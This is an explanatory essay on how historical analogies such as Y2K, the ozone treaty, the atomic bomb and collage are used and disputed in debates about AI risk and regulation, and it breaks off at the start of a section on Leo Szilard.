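# Historical and Technological Analogies in AI Risk Debates, and Why Their Lessons Are Disputed

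## What is an argument by analogy, and which ones are made about AI?

People debating the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with earlier technologies, such as the atomic bomb, recombinant DNA (genetic material that biologists splice together from different organisms), aircraft and electricity. From these comparisons they draw conclusions about how dangerous AI is, how fast it will change the economy and whether governments can control it. Most of this reasoning is argument by analogy: two things are alike in some respects, and the familiar one has a further feature, so the unfamiliar one probably has it too.

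The parts of such an argument have standard names. The *source* is the familiar case, and the *target* is the case it is meant to help explain, which in these debates is AI. The *mapping* is the claim that particular features or causes in the source have counterparts in the target. A *disanalogy* is a difference between the two that bears on the conclusion, and most differences don't. For example, aircraft have wings and AI doesn't, but no argument about safety rules depends on that. When the source is historical, the argument also includes a *reading*, which is an account of what happened, why it happened and whether it went well. People dispute such accounts, including those of the atomic bomb. A physics teacher who compares electric current with water in a pipe can skip this step because nobody disputes what water does in pipes.

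*AI is Like…* (Maas 2023), a review of comparisons for AI written for the Institute for Law & AI, defines a metaphor as an implied comparison between unlike things that have something in common. An analogy also has a "predictive or explanatory effect". Maas uses the two words more or less interchangeably because people seem to process both in similar ways. The difference still matters for judging evidence, because someone who calls a chatbot a "stochastic parrot", meaning that it strings words together by probability without understanding them, has committed to very little until they say what the chatbot will never be able to do.

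### Which similarities count

The philosopher Paul Bartha gives the general form of an argument by analogy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). A source, S, resembles a target, T, in certain known respects. S has some further feature, Q. Therefore T also has Q, or something like it. The conclusion can be false even if the premises are true, so the argument's strength depends on how much the premises support the conclusion.

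Benjamin Franklin used an argument by analogy in his work on lightning. In 1749 he listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including the color of the light, the crooked path, the noise and the power to melt metal. Accepted similarities like these form the *positive analogy*, and accepted differences form the *negative analogy*. The *neutral analogy* consists of properties that the source is known to have but the target may or may not have. The argument's conclusion is that the target has one of these properties too. Franklin knew that pointed metal attracts electrical fluid but not whether it attracts lightning, so he proposed an experiment to find out.

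John Maynard Keynes introduced these terms in 1921. In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse laid out analogies as a table with one column for the source and one for the target. The rows show the similarities and differences between the two cases, and the columns show the causal and other connections within each case.

Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an analogy. In an example Bartha repeats, "has the same color as" for swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" for line segments. Swans of the same color gather in groups, but it doesn't follow that congruent line segments do. An extra similarity can even weaken an argument. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which makes simple life on Mars a little more plausible. Mars today is frozen too, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But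 cold makes life less likely, so the Antarctic microbes are better evidence for life on ancient Mars, even though it was less like Antarctica.

For Hesse, an acceptable analogy must meet three conditions. The source and target must have observable similarities, those similarities must be causally linked in the source to the feature being inferred in the target, and nothing essential to that link can be known to be absent from the target. For example, physicists once modeled heat on the flow of a fluid. When they discovered that heat is not conserved, the analogy became unacceptable by Hesse's standard, because conservation is central to how fluids flow.

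Bartha thinks Hesse was on the right track but too strict in requiring a causal connection. Mathematicians argue by analogy even though geometry has no causes, and Franklin knew of no cause connecting his twelve correlated properties to the thirteenth. Bartha instead requires prior association and potential for generalization. *Prior association* means a clear connection within the source between the shared features and the conclusion, whether a cause, a proof or some other dependable link. *Potential for generalization* means that there is some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, and no critical disanalogy that would prevent it. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, which suggests by analogy that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Bartha's method for testing this analogy is to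 write out the proof for rectangles, note every assumption in it, and check whether any of them fails in three dimensions.

Few comparisons in AI debates explain why the two cases should turn out alike. Suppose somebody argues that AI will become safe because passenger aircraft did. Both are complicated, both come from a small number of large companies, and both frightened people at first. These similarities support the conclusion only if the speaker also explains what made aircraft safe and gives some reason to expect the same of AI.

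### Explaining, picturing, forecasting

People often use analogies to explain something rather than to argue for a conclusion. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, notes that teachers use familiar cases to introduce concepts such as electricity and evaporation. *Copyright lawsuits pose a serious threat to generative AI*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, compares the training of image generators, programs that make pictures from written descriptions, to the way a novice painter copies famous works in a museum, badly at first and then a little better with each attempt. Such an explanation succeeds if the reader understands the process.

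Other comparisons evoke a picture. Some people call large language models "shoggoths", after the shapeless monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, to convey that something alien may lie behind a chatbot's politeness. The image is memorable and may usefully prompt people to ask what the politeness conceals, but it provides no information about the answer.

An analogy is offered as evidence only when someone uses the source case to forecast, as in arguing that because something happened with nuclear weapons, it will likely happen with AI. Such arguments vary enormously in strength. In one of Bartha's stronger examples, engineers can predict the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a model, because the same equations govern both. In a weaker one, Thomas Reid observed in 1785 that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and concluded that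 it was "not unreasonable" to think they had inhabitants. Historical analogies for AI are much closer to Reid's argument, because no shared equations govern chatbots and nuclear weapons.

A weak analogy can still be useful. Bartha distinguishes the claim that an idea deserves investigation from the claim that it is probable to some degree. A comparison with nuclear weapons might justify funding research into how AI could cause a catastrophe without supporting any estimate of the probability, whether 5 percent or 50 percent.

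In practice people shift from one use to another, such as introducing a comparison to explain something and then using it to forecast. Maas writes that a metaphor cannot really be "wrong", only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is fair for explanations and pictures, but not for forecasts, which can be wrong.

### Fifty-five comparisons

Maas collected 55 ways of framing AI from expert, political and public debate, sorted them into five themes, and listed the concerns that each framing brings to policymakers' attention. The selection below gives three framings per theme.

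| Theme | AI as... | Policy concerns that follow |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | a field of science | Open publication, scientific freedom, better reporting of test results |
| | a product | Product safety rules, ordinary purchasing procedures |
| | a black box | Explanations for decisions, accountability, loss of human control |
| How it works | an optimization process | Checks that the system is not pursuing the wrong target |
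| | a foundation for other products | Developers' liability for errors that spread downstream |
| | a pattern-matcher | Bias, and limits on what the technology can ever do |
| How people relate to it | a tool | Reliability and good engineering, with no question of rights |
| | an animal | Protection from abuse, rules on who answers for harm |
| | a legal person | Partial legal standing for practical ends such as liability |
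| What it is used for | a strategic asset, like nuclear weapons | Races between states, global proliferation |
| | the new electricity | Effects across all industries, inequality |
| | an adviser or therapist | Confidentiality, a duty of loyalty to the user |
| What it causes | an environmental pollutant | The energy that training consumes |
| | a toxin in public life | The reliability of information online |
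| | a "black swan" (a rare, unforeseen shock) | Preparation for catastrophes that markets ignore |

The policies conflict. Officials who regard AI as a science will want researchers to publish, while those who regard it as a strategic asset will worry about who reads the papers. Both descriptions may be accurate, even of the same laboratory.

The list also mixes different kinds of entries. Some, such as "autonomous system" or "labor substitute", are closer to plain descriptions than to comparisons, and one can check them against the facts. Others compare AI with a brain, a demon or a mirror. Only a handful name an earlier technology or a period of technological change: nuclear weapons, electricity, fire, the internal combustion engine, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Those few have a history, which forecasters need. The rest can still matter a good deal, since metaphors influence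 how judges and legislators approach a new technology.

### Collage or inspector

Anyone who argues from a past case to AI has to choose the case, interpret it, and decide which parts of it apply to AI. The historical record does not settle any of these judgements.

Memory biases which analogies people choose. Gentner describes an experiment in which participants used popular films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, to come up with a persuasive analogy for a given scenario. When a film resembled the scenario on the surface, 70 percent of participants used it, compared with 30 percent when only the underlying structure matched. Experts are better at recalling cases that share a structure, at least within their own field. Critics of AI risk arguments suspect that advocates deliberately pick the comparisons that suit them.

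A copyright dispute involves the same three judgements on a smaller scale. In January 2023 the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued the companies behind several image generators. The case centered on Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI had trained on billions of images from the web. The artists' lawyer, Matthew Butterick, called the program "a 21st-century collage tool".

Other people chose different sources for the analogy. Maas reports the counter-proposal that the program is more like an "art inspector" who takes every possible measurement of a picture. The digital rights group EFF compared training to indexing pages for a search engine. Another source is the novice painter in the museum. Each source more or less implies a verdict. A collage-maker uses other people's pictures, whereas an inspector or a novice painter looks at them, and looking either falls outside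 copyright law or counts as fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a license.

The source of the analogy, the collage, is also hard to define. Sobel (2024), in *Elements of Style*, asks whether a collage stops being one if the artist tints it blue or works from photocopies in a different size. The artist Jeff Koons scanned magazine pictures into a computer, combined them there and had assistants paint the result on huge canvases, and a federal appeals court still called the designs collages. Sobel concludes that nobody can prove or refute the claim that Stable Diffusion is a collage machine. Although the claim is phrased as a fact, Sobel takes it to stand in for the question of whether people ought to treat the program like a photocopier or like a paintbrush. Sobel adds that the choice matters little in copyright law, because a copyist can infringe with either tool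 and infringement depends on what the copyist took.

The next step is to map the parts of a collage onto the program. A collage contains pieces of other pictures, so something inside the program has to correspond to those pieces. Butterick pointed to the training method, in which developers add noise to an image step by step until only noise remains, and the program learns to reverse the steps. Butterick argued that this amounts to storing a compressed copy of the image, as an MP3 file does with a song. Copyright Lately's *Artists Attack AI* (2023) replied that 5 billion images cannot fit into a 5-gigabyte file. That would leave one byte per image, about enough to store a single letter.

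The arithmetic shows that the program can't hold a usable copy of everything it was trained on, but it could still hold copies of some things. Copyright Lately concedes that bits of artists' signatures and of the photo agency Getty's watermark turn up in the output. Sobel is not persuaded by the related point that the program holds only mathematical patterns, because the copies of photographs on a laptop are also stored as mathematical patterns.

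The artists predicted in their complaint that the program would struggle to draw a dog in a baseball cap eating ice cream, because the training images were unlikely to include one. Copyright Lately tried the request in Midjourney, one of the generators in the lawsuit, and got a serviceable picture in about fifteen seconds. The collage analogy was an odd basis for the prediction anyway, since a collage can combine a dog, a cap and ice cream from separate pictures.

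Sobel also criticizes a rival analogy from the legal scholar Matthew Sag, who compared AI output to papier-mâché, which may show hints of the newsprint in it but resembles no particular article. Sobel's objection, an example of what Bartha means by a critical disanalogy, is that papier-mâché can be made just as well from blank paper, whereas an AI system trained on blank pages would be useless. The expression in the training material must therefore contribute something to the system that the words on newsprint don't contribute to papier-mâché.

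The judge rejected the artists' broadest claim without having to rule on what a collage is. Techdirt's *The AI Copyright Hype* (2024) quotes the judge's finding that it was "simply not plausible" that every training image was copyrighted or that every output derived from copyrighted images. The artists had admitted that outputs were unlikely to look like the training images. The rest of the case continued, and in early 2026 the judge moved the summary judgment hearing, on whether to decide the case without a trial, to February 17, 2027, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (2026).

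Two other federal judges ruled in 2025 that using books to train language models was fair use, but they disagreed about market harm, as the law firm Fenwick explains in *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs*. One held that competition from AI-written work that copies nothing does not count as harm to authors. The other thought it could, though the authors in that case had not shown it. Butterick raised a similar worry in 2023, that Stable Diffusion could flood the market for art. The collage and inspector analogies don't address this worry, because neither a person making collages nor an inspector produces enough pictures to flood a market.

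## Why can the same past event support opposite lessons?

People cite the year-2000 computer bug, or Y2K, both to support warnings about AI and to dismiss them. Many computers stored years as two digits and could mistake 2000 for 1900, and in the late 1990s people feared that banks, power grids and air traffic control would fail at midnight on December 31, 1999, but very little happened. In TechRadar's *AI and the ghosts of tech booms past*, from September 2026, a cybersecurity director concludes that preparation probably averted much of the disruption, and that warnings about AI may come to look hysterical for the same reason. Strom (2026), in *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID Rolled Up*, treats both Y2K and fear of AI as panics. The columnist Peggy Noonan, in *AI is the Y2K crisis, only this time it's real*, also considers Y2K a false alarm but thinks AI is different. The TechRadar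 article and Strom disagree about whether Y2K was a false alarm, while Strom and Noonan disagree about whether AI resembles it.

### What failed, and what the repairs cost

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s left the century out of dates because storage was expensive, and few of them expected their programs to last until 2000. Errors began years before then. Thomas recounts that in 1992 a 104-year-old American woman was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because her record gave her year of birth as "88" (*What Really Happened in Y2K?*, 2017).

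Nobody kept good accounts of what the Y2K repairs cost. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, cites a Commerce Department estimate of about $100 billion for the United States and a consultancy's estimate of up to $225 billion. It also cites worldwide estimates of $320 billion from a market research firm and $500 billion from a *Newsweek* journalist.

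Hundreds of things did go wrong. About 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down, $50 million in Medicare payments arrived a day late, and a video store in New York State mistakenly billed a customer $91,250 for a hundred-year film rental. A faulty repair left the Pentagon unable to process data from some spy satellites for two and a half hours.

The record of Y2K failures is incomplete. Organizations had no reason to publicize faults they had fixed. Officially, 32 governments reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported some in those countries. Thomas lists 15 reported shutdowns of nuclear reactors, whereas the Senate committee found that no Y2K problem anywhere had caused serious disruption. Still, nobody disputes that the failures were far smaller than many people had feared.

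### Six reasons a reading stays open

Nobody can know exactly what the Y2K repairs achieved, because nobody can observe the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without them. Engineers got some evidence of it by setting clocks forward. When Chrysler tried this at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system locked and nobody could get in or out. A Swedish utility tried it in 1998 and its reactor shut down. Such tests show that particular systems would have failed, but not how quickly staff would have recovered or what would have happened if thousands of organizations had had the same trouble on the same morning. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts under United Nations auspices, conceded that the full extent of the threat "will never be known".

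Successful prevention also removes the evidence that it was needed. In *The last word on Y2K*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (2000) imagines a German town that hires rat preventers at great cost before the year 1000. No rats appear, and the city fathers complain that they have paid for nothing. The story makes the city fathers look foolish, but the result would have been the same if the rat preventers were frauds and the town had never been at risk. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) describes how officials who advised waiting risked blame for whatever broke, while those who advised checking everything could credit the program if little went wrong. This made overspending the safe choice for officials, whether or not the danger was real.

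People can mistake luck for skill. At 4 a.m. on January 1, 2000, the systems that report runway visibility at British airfields shut down because their date didn't match a master computer's, but the weather was fine and no one was flying. The timing also helped, because the day was both a public holiday and a Saturday, which gave most offices at least two days to find faults before customers came back. It is similarly unclear whether luck or skill kept nuclear near misses from becoming disasters.

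People can judge the same event differently depending on how long afterward they assess it. In the first days of January 2000, nobody in Britain knew that a laboratory computer system in nine hospitals had begun to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women. More than 150 women got wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and some at high risk were told they needed no further testing. The error was discovered only after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies born with the condition. Many Y2K repairs were also temporary. With a method called windowing, programmers kept two-digit years and had the software treat, for example, 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and all other years as 1920 to 1999, which works only until 2020. Bank tellers are a familiar example outside Y2K, since their numbers grew for decades after cash machines arrived and then fell.

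The lesson also depends on whose outcome counts. Quiggin, in *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, grants that programmers in large organizations did an enormous job and that it worked. A small business owner, told to hire an instant expert or risk collapse, had reason to call the same campaign a hoax. Quiggin was then on the board of a government body that mainly published reports, where the recommended precautions included checking the microwave ovens. For the women in the nine hospitals, the transition was not a success. Anyone who gives a single verdict on Y2K has to weigh these people's outcomes against one another, and most who cite Y2K don't say how they have done so.

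Finally, the lesson depends on how broadly one describes the case. Y2K can be described narrowly, as a known software fault with a fixed deadline and a known repair that went well, or broadly, as one of many occasions when experts warned that a technology would cause a catastrophe. The broad description puts Y2K in a different *reference class*, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to learn from, and groups it with false alarms. Some people use that description to argue against heeding warnings about climate change. Thomas, who thinks the Y2K repairs were necessary, calls that conclusion completely wrong. Quiggin also rejects the parallel, even though he thinks most of the repairs were wasteful, because decades of research support the climate warnings, while almost no peer-reviewed research measured the danger from Y2K. The narrow description offers little reassurance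 about AI, which has no fixed deadline and no known repair.

### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

John Koskinen, who led the White House's Y2K effort, said in the interview *What Happened to Y2K? (2000)* that Y2K passed quietly because the work succeeded, not because there had been no serious problem. The quiet alone can't prove this, and the faults that engineers found in time are better evidence. Thomas led the accounting firm Deloitte's international Y2K consulting and so had a stake in the answer, but gives specific examples. Thomas reports that Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired, that the US Coast Guard found errors that would have cost ships their steering, and that BP's exploration arm thought a single error on its oil platforms justified its entire program.

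The Senate committee also judged the Y2K spending necessary, partly because what it had heard in 1998 and early 1999 made the consequences of inaction look too dire to justify doing less. That reasoning could be sound even if the danger later turned out to be small, just as buying fire insurance is sensible even if the house never burns down. Much of the quarrel over Y2K fails to separate whether the spending was reasonable at the time from whether it made much difference.

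Quiggin also had a stake, having published skeptical columns in 1999. He accepts that a few critical systems needed repair in advance, so his view is less sweeping than the word "hoax" suggests. He argues that everything else could have waited for "fix on failure", the ordinary practice of correcting software when it goes wrong. The scariest predictions concerned embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as elevators and pumps. Quiggin argues that a device that loses the date whenever someone changes its battery can't depend critically on the date.

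The evidence on chips supports him. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts projected that 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips would fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 found a rate of 0.001 percent, at least two thousand times lower, according to the Senate committee, which did not side with the skeptics. Thomas also concedes that suppliers and consultants exaggerated, and says that some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock.

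Another of Quiggin's arguments is weaker. Many organizations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and the consultancy Gartner expected 35 percent of all failures to occur in 1999. On that estimate, there should have been about twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999. No critical system was reported to have failed in 1999, which implied that none would fail in 2000 either. But large organizations had been making repairs for years by 1999, so the lack of reported critical failures that year, like the quiet start to 2000, could mean either that the repairs worked or that few were needed.

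### The countries that spent little

If the repairs prevented a disaster, places that skipped them should have had one. Quiggin's main example is Italy, whose official Y2K committee first met in February 1999. A British task force advised travelers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year, and the American and Australian governments planned to withdraw non-essential embassy staff from some countries they thought unprepared. Italy had some glitches, but nothing essential stopped. A court system in Bari erased its data for 1999, and Telecom Italia sent out bills for the first two months of 1900, as the BBC's *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago* notes. Small firms and schools in the English-speaking countries reopened in January with few problems, though many had done nothing to prepare.

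Defenders of the repairs replied that these places depended less on computers. That may be true of very poor countries, but Quiggin calls it absurd for Italy and adds that countries with older machines and software should have fared worse.

They also replied, more convincingly, that late starters had benefited from other people's work. In 1996, repairing business software cost $1 to $2 per line of code. By 1999, automated tools had cut that to a few pennies, according to the Cooperation Center. A supplier that corrected its product for an American bank had also corrected it for an Italian one. Multinationals spent money abroad too. *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse* reports that Motorola helped its Asian suppliers look for flaws and paid for overtime support for paging and radio networks in Italy. Early starters had tested every kind of equipment and found that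 serious risks arose in only a few situations, so latecomers knew what they could ignore.

Quiggin had already asked why Australia didn't piggyback too if piggybacking worked so well. That question is hard to answer for Australia alone, but it is a weaker objection to the world's spending as a whole, because if every country had waited, there would have been no tools or test results to borrow.

Italy is also a poor example of a country that did nothing. By Quiggin's own account, Italians repaired critical systems, though not thoroughly enough to satisfy most advocates. The Cooperation Center used telephone lines as a rough measure of how many computer systems a country had. It calculated that Italy spent $97 per line in 1999, compared with $195 in the United States and $2 in Bulgaria, which was at the bottom of its index. These figures understate the gap between Italy and the United States,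 because the American figure covers only about a quarter of what the same research firm thought the country had spent in all.

So the low spenders provide good evidence that much of the checking in offices, schools and small firms was unnecessary. They provide much less evidence about what would have happened if the big banks, telephone companies and power utilities had left their systems alone, because hardly any did.

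### Putting numbers on the dispute

A small calculation shows how much depends on this side evidence. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Take three hypotheses about Y2K and start by giving each the same probability, one third:

- Prevention: the danger was real and the repairs worked.
- Exaggeration: the danger was never serious.
- Luck: the danger was real, the repairs were not enough, and the world got away with it.

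Suppose a quiet new year has a probability of 0.90 if prevention is true, 0.99 if exaggeration is true and 0.30 if luck is true. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities on evidence, multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. The starting probabilities are equal, so they cancel. The three remaining numbers add up to 2.19, so prevention gets 0.90 ÷ 2.19, or about 41 percent. Exaggeration gets 45 percent and luck 14 percent.

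The quiet night is therefore evidence against luck, but, as with the rat preventers, it does almost nothing to distinguish between the other two explanations.

Low spenders also escaped disaster. This would be unlikely if repairs had prevented it, because those who made few repairs should have suffered. If the finding has a probability of only 0.1 under prevention, 0.8 under exaggeration and 0.3 under luck, adding it raises the probability of exaggeration to 81 percent.

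Someone who thinks low spenders benefited from shared repairs will object to the 0.1. Raising it to 0.5 and changing nothing else brings prevention back up to 34 percent.

| Hypothesis | Start | After the quiet new year | After adding low spenders (0.1 under prevention) | Same, with shared repairs (0.5 under prevention) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 33% | 41% | 9% | 34% |
| Exaggeration | 33% | 45% | 81% | 59% |
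| Luck | 33% | 14% | 9% | 7% |

Both sides can accept every fact about Italy and still reach very different conclusions, because they disagree about how likely Italy was to escape harm if the danger was real. Narrowing the dispute to this question helps somewhat. Although nobody can rerun 1999, historians could investigate how many Italian systems ran on software that foreign suppliers had already corrected.

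Exaggeration stays ahead in the last column unless the number under prevention rises above 0.88. The result also depends on the equal starting probabilities. A programmer who had spent two years fixing serious faults might begin with 60 percent on prevention and 20 percent on each of the others. With the shared-repairs figure, that programmer's probability for prevention stays at about 60 percent, while the other two move to about 35 and 4 percent.

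The three hypotheses are also cruder than what informed people believe. Thomas and Quiggin could probably both accept that the danger was serious in some large systems and trivial in most other places, which is neither prevention nor exaggeration as defined here. They would still disagree about how many systems were in each group and how much of that anyone could have known in 1998.

### A firmer reading: the ozone layer

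Some historical readings are much more secure. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorine from CFCs would destroy the high-altitude ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve CFC production over about a decade. Later amendments phased out production entirely.

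No disaster followed here either, but this time scientists could measure the danger directly. In 1987 a research aircraft flew into the ozone hole and found that ozone fell where a reactive form of chlorine rose. Instruments around the world recorded CFCs building up in the air before the treaty and slowly declining after it took effect. Prevention did not remove the evidence, because CFCs last for decades and the hole still opens every southern spring. Producers who ignored the rules also created an accidental test. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

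The counterfactual is also much better understood than the one for Y2K. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world in which production of ozone-destroying chemicals kept growing by 3 percent a year. In the simulation, 17 percent of the ozone was gone by 2020 and about two thirds by 2065. The chemistry in such models comes from laboratory measurements, and researchers can check the models against the ozone losses that did occur. No comparable model exists of what unrepaired computers would have done to the economy.

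The simulation shows what unrestricted CFCs would have done to the ozone layer, but not what governments and companies would have done without a treaty. The United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and manufacturers might have found substitutes anyway. So it is easier to be confident that cutting CFCs averted serious damage than to say how much the treaty contributed to those cuts. Even so, hardly anyone now argues that the danger was imaginary or that the world was merely lucky.

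When people compare the Montreal Protocol with proposals to regulate AI, they argue mostly about how well the two cases match. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and a small number of companies build *frontier AI*, the most capable models at a given time. The treaty also began with partial cuts, which governments tightened as the evidence improved, and this appeals to people who want to regulate AI before they fully understand it. But the differences are large. CFCs had a limited set of uses, and companies could replace them and go on selling refrigerators. Nobody has a substitute for advanced AI that offers the same economic and military advantages without the risks. Scientists could also measure how much ozone was left in units that everyone accepted, but they have no such measurement of how close AI is to causing a catastrophe.

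## What does the building of the atomic bomb teach about AI?

People disagree about both the history of the atomic bomb and whether AI resembles it, whereas they largely agree about what happened to the ozone layer and argue only about the resemblance. In a September 2026 article for War on the Rocks, Gibbons writes that the comparison with nuclear weapons seems to have won out over all the others for AI. Part of that comparison concerns the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Some officials want to repeat it for AI, while other people think it began with a mistaken fear and should serve as a warning.

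### From fission to the first test

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany for London, thought of a nuclear chain reaction. If one neutron, a particle found in the nuclei of atoms, could make an atom release two neutrons, those could set off two more atoms, then four, then eight, and the material would give off enormous energy. Szilard knew of no material that behaved this way, but he patented the idea in 1934 and asked the British government to keep the patent secret.

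In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium atom. A chain reaction was now plausible if each split released enough new neutrons. Szilard, by then in New York, tried to persuade physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the question. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) recounts that Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first replied "Nuts!" but agreed to hold back a paper after Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him. Leading British physicists promised to cooperate. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused, and in April 1939 it published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). A week later Germany held a secret meeting on fission and started a project in its war office.

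That August, Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt by letter that Germany might build a uranium bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee, which did very little. The British moved faster. Early in 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, estimated that a bomb would need only a pound or two of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, rather than the tons estimated earlier. Their memorandum started the British program, as the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* explains, and in July 1941 a British report concluded that a bomb was practical. The head of the American committee filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist from the British program, eventually flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered, and won over several influential Americans. In September 1942 General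 Leslie Groves of the US Army took charge of the American program.

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts the cost of the whole American effort at $1.8 billion. Only $15 million of that was spent in the three years before Groves took charge. At its peak, the project employed about 125,000 people and used 0.4 percent of the country's economic output. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the first test followed in July, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

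### Copying the winner

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. His department has posted that "AI is the next Manhattan Project", according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*. The essay *Notes on Dark Sun* traces some of the current interest in the bomb's history to *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 work that predicted and promoted such a project for AI. The White House's Genesis Mission, which is building an AI platform for science with private partners, has also used Manhattan Project language.

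The project did succeed, and on a tight schedule. Ord attributes this partly to its managers' unusual willingness to fund every route at once. They built both a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb, which required different designs, and tried several ways of separating uranium, because they were willing to waste money to save time. The United States dropped one bomb of each kind on Japan, three days apart.

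People who want to copy the Manhattan Project disagree about what made it work. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* credits the Army, which built, guarded and supplied the secret cities. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) credits talent and steady research funding, and warns that China has learned this lesson while America risks forgetting it. The budget can support either view. About two thirds of the money went on construction and only 8 percent on scientific work, but Ord points out that scientists were cheap to hire and almost impossible to replace. Many were refugees. Fourteen physicists and chemists who had won or would win Nobel Prizes left Germany soon after Hitler came to power. This history suggests that a government might do more for its AI program by granting visas than by building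 a secret city.

### Was Germany close?

Fear of a German bomb drew many of the scientists into the work. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) argues that they were racing an opponent who had dropped out. In June 1942 Germany decided against a large program because its leaders expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the workers and materials for other weapons. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* also says the Germans had concluded by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. So the American crash program began at about the time the Germans decided against one.

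Belfield fears that AI researchers will make the same mistake. They might become convinced that China is about to build dangerous AI first, campaign for an all-out American effort, and discover too late that nobody else was making such an effort.

Ord takes the German threat more seriously, even in hindsight. German physicists understood by July 1940 that plutonium could fuel a bomb. In April 1942 they showed that a reactor could produce more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. Germany also spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project, so it had the industrial capacity. After the war Werner Heisenberg, the program's leading physicist, recognized that the physicists could have used the April result to argue for a much bigger effort, but they never did. If Ord is right, Germany did not build a bomb partly because of a decision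 that could have gone the other way.

The two disagree less about whether the Allies should have started. Belfield concedes that the scientists were arguably right, given what they knew. One commenter objected that the essay never considers what would have happened if the scientists' fears had been correct. Even a modest chance that Hitler would be the only leader with atomic bombs might have justified the project. Belfield also mentions that countries can underestimate their rivals, as when American analysts expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build a bomb and it needed four years. Another commenter complained that such cases didn't affect the essay's conclusions. Belfield replied that the essay was a cautionary tale and made no claim about which error is more common. The essay therefore gives AI researchers a reason to check whether they are in a race, but no estimate of how likely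 they are to be wrong.

The decision to continue the project is harder to defend. In late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned from a British colleague that there was no German program left to deter, and resigned. No other scientist left the project for that reason. Germany had surrendered two months before the first test, and Japan had no serious program. Anyone proposing a race to build AI could learn from this to say in advance what evidence would lead them to stop, because people are unlikely to halt a project that has 125,000 workers and is nearly finished.

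Better intelligence would have helped, and Ord is surprised by how little the Americans and British spied on the German program. In 1943, because they did not know how far Germany had progressed, American scientists began theoretical work on radioactive poisons in case Germany was preparing to use them. But information can also speed up a race. Ord thinks that if the Germans had known in 1942 what the Americans were doing, they would very likely have expanded their program.

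Nobody knows how much later the bomb would have come if the United States had not rushed to build it. Belfield suggests perhaps a decade, by which time Stalin would have been dead and an agreement to control the weapon might have been easier. *Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb* estimates a delay of only several years, after which more than one country would probably have built it. A delay is much less attractive if it ends with several countries getting the bomb at once.

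### What Szilard's warnings achieved

Szilard appeals to people who worry about AI because he seems to have foreseen a dangerous technology and acted years in advance. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* tells the familiar version of the story, in which the letter to Roosevelt eventually led to the Manhattan Project.

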